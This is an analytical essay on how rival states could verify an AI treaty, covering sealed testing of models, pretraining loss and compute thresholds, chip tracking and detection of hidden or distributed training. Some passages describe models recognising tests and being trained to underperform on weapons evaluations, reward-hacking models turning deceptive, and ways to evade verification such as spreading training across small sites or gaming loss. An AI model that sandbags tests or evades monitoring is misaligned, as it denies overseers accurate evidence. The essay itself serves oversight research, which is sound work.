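The United Nations brief on verification says that some recent chips can already support the basic exchange, in which two parties both review the code, run it on private inputs and learn only the final result. Scher and Thiergart consider the method mostly solved in principle. One practical difficulty is that developers often modify a model between outside testing and release, and any change alters the hash. Scher and Thiergart suggest a tamper-proof record of changes, so that a treaty could allow small changes and require a new test after large ones.

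B cannot read the questions, so it has to worry about what A might learn from the score. A could write questions that draw commercial or military secrets out of the model and encode the answers in the score. A yes-or-no result reveals at most one bit of information per run, while a score from 0 to 1,000 can reveal about ten. B would therefore want a coarse result and a strict limit on the number of runs.

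B also has to worry that A has made the test so easy that all of B's models reach the limit. The sealed environment can't prevent this, because the program would run a bad test just as it would a good one. One remedy would be to also test published models that both sides regard as harmless. If those reach the limit too, the test is too broad. A's own models should also take A's test, so that A faces the same consequences as B if the test is too easy. Since A could train its models on the questions it wrote, they would have to take B's test as well.

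Under this arrangement, the governments have to trust a chip instead of each other. In November 2024, when Scher and Thiergart were writing, the sealed mode on Nvidia's H100 worked on only one chip at a time. Large models need more than one. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would need at least nine H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Nvidia also had not designed the feature to resist advanced physical attacks, and B's engineers might have the machine in their own building. They could sign false results if they extracted the chip's private key, or steal A's test if they broke into the sealed environment.

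Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take one to four years, or until late 2028 at the latest, to develop a way to prove that the deployed model is the same as the tested one. Secure testing could take multiple years longer if existing chips have flaws that nobody can repair. The United Nations brief warns that sealed computing is unlikely to be safe against every state-level attacker. It also reports that optimists expect hardware-based verification between states in general to take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while pessimists think it is impossible.

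The parties could reduce the physical risk by running the tests in a neutral data centre that they build and guard together. They would still have to trust the chips' designers, which for a Chinese government using Nvidia chips means trusting an American company. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a state which helps develop a verification system may hide a backdoor in it to fake compliance. They suggest developing such systems in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. That should work better for software than for circuits inside a finished chip, which are much harder to inspect.

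### Late results, weak tests and models that recognise them

Even a perfectly secure test of a finished model comes after training. A result before release may still be early enough for a weapons treaty, and the American order relies on the time between training and release, but a state can use a model for cyber operations without ever releasing it. Developers also save copies of a model throughout training, so evaluators could test those copies and stop the run when one reaches the limit, although these tests can miss abilities that the model acquires in post-training. A treaty could combine the two definitions by using compute to decide which runs to test early.

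A weak testing effort is harder to deal with, because it is much easier to prove that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Suppose a model finds a serious software flaw in 1 percent of its attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt will almost certainly see it fail. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent, and with 500 it is over 99 percent. An attacker who can automatically check whether an attempt worked may be able to make far more than 500.

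Better technique can have the same effect as more attempts. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", an instruction that greatly improved performance on many tasks. Anyone who tested a model before researchers discovered this instruction would have underestimated what the model could do.

A treaty could respond by specifying the effort as well as the questions, including how many attempts to allow, which software tools to use, and how much extra training to give the model on similar tasks. It could set the limit below the level that worries the parties and require new tests when techniques improve. It could also let the rival's experts run the test, since they have a strong incentive to look for the highest score. But they would need much more access than a fixed list of questions requires, perhaps including the ability to retrain the model or examine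 its internal workings. Scher and Thiergart think sealed environments might accommodate this, but with considerable complexity, because the two sides would have to agree on what code the evaluators may run and what they may see. The elicitation methods are themselves sensitive, so each state may hold back its best ones. Scher and Thiergart also think researchers might develop a way to prove sufficient effort within one to five years, but note that this may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

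Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Recent models sometimes write, while working through a task, that it looks like an evaluation. Recognition directly undermines alignment evaluations, which examine how a model chooses to behave, because good behaviour under observation is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. A weapons test measures what a model can do, and a model that recognises the test may still do its best. Recognition alone therefore does not make the result wrong, but it is one of the two things a model would need to fail on purpose, along with choosing to underperform.

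The other half is a reason to fail. A developer who wants to avoid the treaty's obligations could train the model to give poor answers whenever a question looks like part of a weapons test. Hiding the questions from the developer helps only a little, because the model can easily recognise questions about nerve agents whatever their exact wording. Extra training inside the sealed environment might restore the hidden ability. Evaluators could also compare the secret score with the model's performance on ordinary work of similar difficulty, and be suspicious of a model that excels at pharmaceutical chemistry but fails every question about nerve agents. But to act on that suspicion, the parties would have to agree on how well a good chemist should do on the test, even though only one of them has read it.

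## The case for other observable measures and combined definitions

A rival state can check training compute fairly easily, but compute is only loosely related to danger. Tests of a model's weapons skills measure the danger but are almost impossible for a rival to check. Several people have proposed measures that fall in between, such as the size of the developer, the number of chips in a building or how well a model predicts text. None of these would require a government to reveal how it tests for weapons skills, but each is useful only if another state can check it and it tracks what a model can do.

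Heim and Koessler rated eleven measures for use in domestic regulation in 2024. The table gives their ratings for four of them.

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Outsiders can verify it | Difficulty of evasion | Known before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Pretraining loss | Medium to high | Medium | High | No |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
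| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |

None of the eleven measures is rated "high" in both of the first two columns. The ratings are first-pass judgements and assume that an outsider has a domestic regulator's access, which a rival state would not have. Still, they suggest why treaty negotiators might combine measures instead of looking for a perfect one.

### The size of the developer

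Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, published a framework in June that combines a compute threshold with financial ones. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four dangers, including biological weapons and offensive cyber operations, and publish summaries of the results. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and says it may then make sense to add a threshold based on capabilities.

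Anthropic wrote the framework mainly for the American government, which can demand a company's accounts. A foreign government would find the financial figures harder to check. Companies have wide discretion over what counts as AI revenue, especially if they use AI to improve an older product such as advertising. Wages and electricity prices differ between countries, so the same research programme may cost over $1 billion in one and much less in another. A military laboratory may have no revenue and a secret budget.

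Money is also a weak guide to capability. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, renting the chips for a run of 10^27 operations would cost about $700 million. A new company with rich investors and few customers could pay for that run, spend another $200 million on staff and experiments, and remain outside the framework even though its model used a hundred times the compute limit. The money criteria can only exempt developers who are over that limit, which makes sense for a regulator who wants to spare small firms but offers little to a state worried about its rivals.

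A developer's size could be more useful for deciding whom to inspect. Once a treaty covers a developer, it can require the developer to declare everything it trains, including small biological tools and models distilled from larger ones, without a separate argument about each model's compute. Inspectors would need technical details that companies prefer to keep private. Under Anthropic's framework, independent evaluators would receive unredacted risk reports but could not disclose a model's architecture, cost or size, which are some of the details another state would need to estimate training compute.

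### Chips held in one place

A treaty could also apply to anyone who owns a large enough cluster of chips. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, had a threshold for models and also required reports on clusters above a certain number of operations per second. Another state can check compliance with such a rule without learning anything about the models, if it can find the building and count the chips.

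The chip count measures how much training the owner could do. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations per second in training, would reach 10^25 operations in 29 days and about 1.3 × 10^26 in a year. But the owner might train nothing and spend the whole year running finished models for customers, because, as Heim and Koessler point out, the same infrastructure can train models or deploy them.

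A developer could also split a training run between several sites, each just below the limit, so a treaty would have to count all the chips under common control together. Even then, a chip count would miss a model that gained dangerous skills with little compute, through distillation. Heim and Koessler think high thresholds of computing capacity are useful for identifying the few large cloud companies that should have to know who their customers are. A treaty could similarly use cluster size to decide which buildings need inspectors.

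### How developers divide their computing

Inspectors who know how many chips a company has may still want to know how it uses them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their computing goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that independent auditors verify the reports. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, wants companies to be able to prove that they are slowing down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also lists compute allocation among three measures that the company wants the public to see and outside evaluators to monitor.

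Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how the disclosures would work:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log includes the chip-hours, the type of chip, the owner, the code and the data.
2. It converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs by whether they could make AI more capable. It also estimates how much computing was idle.
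3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not improving capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In their example, capabilities research takes 66 percent of a company's computing in normal times and 20 percent during an agreed slowdown.

These reports would cover work that a threshold for finished models can miss, such as trial runs and the answers that models generate during reinforcement learning. They are a better guide to how fast a developer is progressing than to how capable any one model is. The shares they list are also hard to interpret without totals. A company that uses 20 percent of a million chips for capabilities research devotes about three times as many chips to it as one that uses 66 percent of a hundred thousand. A treaty would therefore need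 absolute amounts, which companies may be less willing to publish.

Auditors would have to establish that the company uses its known chips as it claims and has no hidden ones. Lifland points out hidden chips would undermine nearly any limit on AI development, including a rule that training runs need approval. Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure would work against a determined cheater. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, but nobody has tested that figure against a government that wants to cheat. They also admit capabilities research is hard to distinguish from other research. They would count any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety.

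Secret tests would complicate the audit, because a weapons test run on a company's chips would also appear in the log. Dean and Larsen's log would include a transcript of each internal use of a model, except where the company has agreed to retain no data. A government would need that exception to keep its test secret. The auditors would then see which model the government used and how many tokens the test took, but not what the government asked, and the company might be able to hide other work under the same exception.

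### Effective compute

Effective compute adjusts for better training methods. If a new method achieves the same performance with a third of the computation, a run of 10^25 FLOP using that method has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A treaty that set its limit in effective compute would not have to lower the limit every time methods improved.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as the same performance. One method might triple efficiency at programming and do nothing for chemistry, so the same model could have two different values of effective compute. The parties would have to agree on a test, and effective compute tracks risk only as well as that test does. If they chose a weapons test, the conversion factor would depend on evidence that most of them could not see. If they chose a public benchmark, developers could train their models to underperform on it. If they chose pretraining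 loss, they could limit loss directly instead.

The parties would also have to agree on when to measure. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could therefore have an effective compute of up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP by the time it is released.

Inspectors would probably have to study the new training method, or compare it with the old one in trial runs, to verify the conversion factor. Either would expose one of a developer's most valuable secrets. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 not to use effective compute, although they thought it promising for research and already suitable for companies' internal decisions. They cited the lack of a standard method and of access to models, and both would be greater obstacles between rival states.

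### Pretraining loss

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on that text is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always assigned the actual next token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

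Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI developers use loss to set shared safety standards. His essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that most of what AI models can do comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is the best guide to progress in AI. The essay includes OpenAI's record of loss on internal code that the company keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years.

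Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would therefore commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross the first one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

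Pachocki was addressing companies, but loss has two advantages for a treaty. It reflects better training methods as well as more computation, so nobody has to estimate algorithmic efficiency separately. The test material is also harmless. The parties could use ordinary text written after the model finished training, score the model on it automatically and publish everything afterwards. Inspectors would need access to the model as it was at the end of pretraining, but neither side would have to reveal anything about weapons.

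#### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he finds three faults with it as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the loss by altering how they train the model or format the evaluation. A limit on loss would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path".

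Kaplan supports the first point by citing models with similar losses but very different scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. The table gives the figures reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news article.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
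| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |

A treaty covering models with a loss below 0.89 would have included GPT-4.5 but missed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The Chinese column *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) also concludes that a limit on loss could stop the weaker model and let the stronger one through.

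OpenAI's data supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, apart from GPT-4.5, came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining has improved rapidly since GPT-5.3, so loss may be a better measure of recent progress than of progress from 2023 to 2025.

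In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve without a fall in loss, using open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52 percent as fast as scores at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the same held more generally, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress. Ivanov is not sure the result generalizes, especially since a cap would push developers to put more effort into other ways of improving models.

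These scores measure general ability, so they don't directly show how well loss tracks skill with weapons. But Kaplan mentions that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and both matter for weapons. Some of the skills that loss misses are therefore probably dangerous.

#### How a developer could change its loss

Two companies can report different losses for equally good models because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens, with an average loss of 0.80 per token, while another splits it into 400 tokens, with an average loss of 0.50. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second looks far more advanced when loss is measured per token. Davidmanheim gives this as a reason not to compare OpenAI's figures with those of Anthropic, whose models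 use many more tokens per word. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives both models a loss of 0.2 per character. The parties would also have to test every model on the same text, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code.

Deliberate cheating is harder to fix. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that assigns the letter "Z" a probability of zero. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a "Z", so a very capable model would appear very weak. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones, or be unable to agree on whether something is a trick. For instance, a developer could have good technical reasons to train a model on a task other than predicting the next token. Larsen and colleagues would let auditors read the training code and data,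 and give a suspicious model extra training to bring out hidden abilities. A rival state's inspectors would need the same access, so checking perplexity could expose much more than checking a compute total.

Kaplan's warning about reinforcement learning mainly concerns models that learn to cheat for rewards and then become deceptive in other ways. Reinforcement learning also poses a simpler problem for a weapons treaty, because a state could avoid the treaty's obligations by stopping pretraining just short of the limit and putting the rest of its computing into reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through post-training alone.

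If the treaty used loss to ban models, developers could also keep improving their methods while they waited at the limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned of this. Larsen and colleagues add that someone could steal those methods, or that a developer who abandoned the limit could catch up very quickly.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki acknowledges that loss is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture advances outside pretraining, and he also proposes limits based on "other measurements". Despite their criticisms, Larsen and colleagues favour a limit on loss, provided that a reasonable third party adjudicates. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring overall capability requires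 tests, so coaching would remain a problem, but states could share tests of general mathematics or programming much more easily than tests on nerve agents.

### Testing in two stages

Drafters who combine measures must choose between "and" and "or". Anthropic's framework joins its compute criterion to its financial criteria with "and", so it covers fewer developers than compute alone would. A treaty that covered any model above 10^25 FLOP *or* below a certain loss would catch some models that either measure alone would miss, but it would also catch more harmless ones. Covering harmless models is acceptable only if the first consequence of being covered is mild.

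One way to keep it mild is to make testing the first consequence, as in Heim and Koessler's design for domestic regulation. Between states that keep their weapons tests secret, it could work as follows:

1. The treaty sets a public trigger, either a fixed amount of compute or one that moves with the largest known run. It could add other triggers, such as loss.
2. Developers declare each run that will pass the trigger, and inspectors check the declaration.
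3. The developer's own government runs its secret tests on the model by a fixed deadline, before anyone uses the model outside the tests.
4. The government reports which of a few danger levels the model has reached, but not the questions or the score.
5. The treaty lists the obligations for each level, such as stronger protection against theft or a ban on publishing the model's parameters.

Domestic regulators already use cheap measures in this way. Heim and Koessler give the example of the American Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a certain level and only then thoroughly assesses the ecological risk.

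The design makes a badly chosen threshold less harmful. If 10^25 FLOP is too low, the parties test some harmless models and release them from further obligations, whereas a ban at that level would have blocked those models altogether. Drafters could therefore choose a lower threshold than they would accept for a ban. The design would still miss dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody would have to test them.

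Each state would also learn more than it does now. It would know that a rival was training a large model, roughly when the run would finish and when the test result was due. A missing result would be an obvious violation, whatever the test contained. The rival's government would keep its test questions, pass marks and elicitation methods secret.

But the danger level would still be self-reported, so the other parties would have to take it on trust. Even an honest government might have no test for some weapons. The American threshold covers only cyber capabilities, for example, so it could not support a report on chemical weapons. Two honest governments with different pass marks could also assign different danger levels to equally capable models.

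If the developer published the model, a rival could check the result itself by downloading the model and running its own secret tests. With a closed model, the rival would have to send its questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could read them. A sealed test might solve that problem if the hardware were secure enough, but the parties would then be relying on a protected test instead of national reports.

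The treaty could require some precautions for every model above the compute trigger and let a government remove them after a reassuring test, as Heim and Koessler suggest for domestic rules. Or it could add precautions only after an alarming test. A dishonest government would lie about the results under either design, so any obligation that must not depend on a rival's honesty, such as declaring the training run, is safer in the compute stage.

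How far a government can trust a rival's test results also depends on the danger being tested for. The American and Chinese governments both have reason to keep terrorists from using AI to make a nerve agent, and a government that lied about a model's chemistry skills to avoid securing it would put its own citizens at risk. Neither has the same reason to be honest about a model that is good at breaking into the other's computers. A two-stage treaty could rely on each country's own tests to decide which models need safeguards against terrorists, but for cyber weapons it would need a measure that the rival can check.

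## What inspectors can verify about training compute

A compute threshold is useful to rivals only if they can check each other's figures, and no law has yet tested whether they can. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own reports, with no independent technical way to check them. Within one country, the threat of punishment may be enough to deter false reports. California's SB 53, which regulates developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, carries penalties of up to $1 million, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). A government can't fine a rival government for lying, so a treaty needs some way to detect false reports.

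*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, divides the inspectors' work into three tasks: tracking new chips into monitored sites, finding existing chips outside them, and checking what the chips at monitored sites are doing. A state that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever task the inspectors did worst, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, treats a verification system as roughly as strong as its weakest part.

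### Tracking new chips

New chips are the easiest to follow because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, the parties would halt production there.

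In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) describes how inspectors could track chips. They would watch the factories and follow each batch through cutting and packaging. If a batch went missing, whoever last held it would be responsible. A register would list each chip's serial number and final owner, and inspectors would later visit randomly chosen chips to confirm that the owner still had them. Chips could also prove their location by responding to signals from servers around the world, since the response delay limits how far a chip can be from each server. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location.

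The supply chain spans both sides of the rivalry. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, includes China's SMIC among the few companies that fabricate cutting-edge chips, so the United States would want inspectors in Chinese factories. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that the tracking works and do not specify how the two governments would check each other's tracking.

If it works, hidden chips are mainly a problem at the start of a treaty, since a state could only hide chips it already had.

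### Finding hidden chips

Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and it is still high. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15 percent of the chips.

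States can use satellites to look for each other's data centres without permission. The best public evidence that this works comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to identify data centres in satellite images. It found every sampled site above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four sites below that level, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts.

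Large computing sites are easier to detect than small ones, mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of air-cooled chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records are also of limited use for finding small sites, because millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much power as a site with 100 H100s.

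Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study using open sources. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the classifier searched for buildings that nobody had tried to hide, and a government could put a data centre underground, disguise it as a factory or generate its power off the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but think a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide. They acknowledge that researchers have studied concealment very little.

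Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, judge that a state trying to hide chips could power and cool 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, and that heat sensors would probably miss them once they were running, except in calm, shallow water. Repairs would be a much bigger problem for the state. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected interruptions came about every three hours, and fixing such faults often means unplugging or cleaning a part by hand. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted every half hour, and its chips would be sealed in steel capsules under the sea. The builders would also need specialised cable-laying ships, and only about 60 exist. Teague and colleagues think a state that cheated would more likely build underground or disguise a site on land.

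### How much a hidden site could train

The danger of a hidden site depends on the treaty's threshold. The table shows how long clusters of H100s would take to reach three thresholds if each chip ran at 40 percent of its rated speed of 990 trillion operations per second.

| Chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
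| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) figure of 730 days for 16 chips to reach 10^24 operations assumes full speed.

Satellites work reasonably well for a threshold of 10^26, because a site needs about 8,000 H100s to reach it within a year, which is close to the size the classifier could reliably find. They work poorly for 10^25, the EU's figure, because 1,000 chips cooled by a hospital-style chiller could reach it in under ten months. The same site could reach 10^24, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, in only a month. These times will shorten as chips improve, and 8-bit arithmetic already roughly doubles the H100's speed.

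Even the highest threshold would be hard to enforce if a cluster were successfully hidden. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach 10^26 operations in 29 days, so inspectors would have to find it within weeks of the start of training.

Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. One such cluster would take ten years to reach 10^24 operations, so it matters only if its owner can combine it with others.

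### Training spread over many small sites

Chips in an ordinary training run exchange results after every step, over connections that carry hundreds of gigabits per second. Newer methods need much less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for a number of steps, then sends the others a compressed summary of how its copy has changed. The sites average the changes and continue from the result. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), these methods cut communication by a factor of up to about 500, which makes ordinary internet connections usable.

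Rahman, who works at MIRI, simulated a developer who uses these methods to evade MIRI's draft agreement. The developer keeps every site within the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored chips. The sites communicate at 100 megabits per second, a typical speed for home internet, and the developer has up to two years. The table gives the cheapest arrangement Rahman found for each threshold. Its last column shows how much compute a single data centre would need to train an equally good model.

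| Threshold (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Single-site equivalent (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

At 10^24 operations the evasion is easy, since the developer needs only two sets of 16 H100s in two ordinary buildings. At 10^26 it is wasteful. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Small sites also have little memory, which forces the developer to train a smaller model than the compute would justify. The 10^26 run uses about 75,000 H100s and produces a model that a single data centre could match with about a fifth of the compute. In one data centre, the same chips could reach 10^26 operations in 39 days.

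Rahman had to extrapolate to larger runs than anyone has tried with these methods. The assumptions were mostly pessimistic about the developer's chances, and some have already proved too pessimistic. In the original simulator, sites could compress their updates 16-fold, but the developers of Covenant-72B, a model trained this way, later managed 146-fold with negligible loss of quality.

MIRI's draft already required chips that work together over a network to be registered if their combined computing power exceeded the limit. But inspectors who found one small cluster might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore adds a memory limit and requires any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory to be registered, however slow its chips are. This limit targets chips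 like Nvidia's A100, which have a lot of memory for their speed and let a small site hold a larger model. MIRI estimates that secretly training a frontier-scale model would then cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites.

The new limit seems to leave a gap, because a set of 16 H100s has exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory and would still be exempt. Rahman's cheapest arrangements for 10^24 and 10^26 both use sets of this size, so the new rule would not require their individual sites to be registered.

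MIRI also relies on whistleblowers, inspections of suspicious sites, and collecting most existing chips when the treaty begins. These measures are much more promising against thousands of sites than against two. A developer with thousands of sites must buy tens of thousands of chips without attracting attention and send technicians to every site. Any of those technicians might talk, whereas a handful of trusted people could run two sites.

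Inspecting suspicious sites also takes political courage. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which may not refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever done so.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors at a declared data centre know where the chips are but not what they are computing. They can count the chips to get an upper limit on how much computation the site could do in a given time. A site with 1,000 H100s would need 117 days at full speed to reach 10^25 operations. The limit is much less useful for a site with 100,000 chips, which could reach 10^26 operations within a month. The owner may say that the chips were serving customers, and inspectors need some way to check this.

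Shavit proposed the scheme from which many later ones descend. It works as follows:

1. At random times, software built into each chip copies the part of the model held in the chip's memory and records a hash of it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the settings, the order of the data and copies of the whole model saved along the way.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips for tampering and collect the recorded hashes.
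4. For each hash, the developer must produce the transcript of the run that it came from.
5. Inspectors pick a few short segments of the run and repeat them, starting from one saved copy of the model and checking that they arrive very close to the next. They can't expect an exact match, because the hardware introduces small random differences.
6. If the transcript is genuine, inspectors can calculate the training compute from it.

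The scheme is practical because inspectors need to find a record of a forbidden run on only one chip. If a share *q* of a country's chips took part in the run, and each of those chips has a probability *v* of holding a record of it, the chance of finding at least one record in *s* random checks is 1 − (1 − *qv*)^*s*. A run of about 10^25 operations, spread over a year, would occupy around 314 H100s at full speed, so *q* is about 0.3 percent in a country with 100,000 chips. If each chip makes a record every ten days on average and inspectors look back over a month, *v* is about 95 percent. Inspectors would then have a 90 percent chance of catching the run with 771 checks a year.

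The work grows quickly as the threshold falls. In the same country, a run of about 10^26 operations would take 60 checks, but one the size of GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23, would take more than 24,000. For a worldwide threshold of 10^25, with 10 million chips each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. At that rate, the 20.2 million chips that Epoch counted would need about 470 inspectors, and also lowering the threshold to 10^24 would raise that to about 4,700. In Shavit's calculation, the 90 percent chance is guaranteed only for runs that reach twice the threshold.

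Shavit left the problem of forged transcripts unsolved. A developer might invent a legal training run that appears to produce the recorded values, or divide one long run into several short ones and claim that each started afresh. Dividing a run is especially relevant to a compute threshold, because every piece could fall below it. Rules could require every run to start from random values generated by a known formula, so that inspectors can recognise a real beginning. But researchers have already defeated earlier methods of checking training records, and a government could spend more on a forgery than on the original run.

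The chips can also do work unrelated to AI, such as climate modelling, and there is no reliable way under the scheme to identify which jobs should be recorded. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, at least at first. Inspectors could vouch only for the chips that a state allowed them to monitor.

### More layers of checking

Baker and colleagues would combine six types of evidence, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them:

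- Security features inside the AI chips could record and sign what the chips compute.
- Network taps could copy a sample of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work.
- Sensors could measure power use and other physical signs of activity.
- Whistleblower programmes could reward employees for reporting violations.
- Inspectors could interview employees.
- National intelligence agencies could look for evidence on their own.

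The features inside the chips would reveal the most, but they are hard to trust. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Many such flaws cannot be fixed once a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors are separate devices, so engineers could design them for security and add them to existing data centres. But the best taps would require changes to the hardware that connects the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic in a way both sides could trust, but the gateway is only a schematic design so far.

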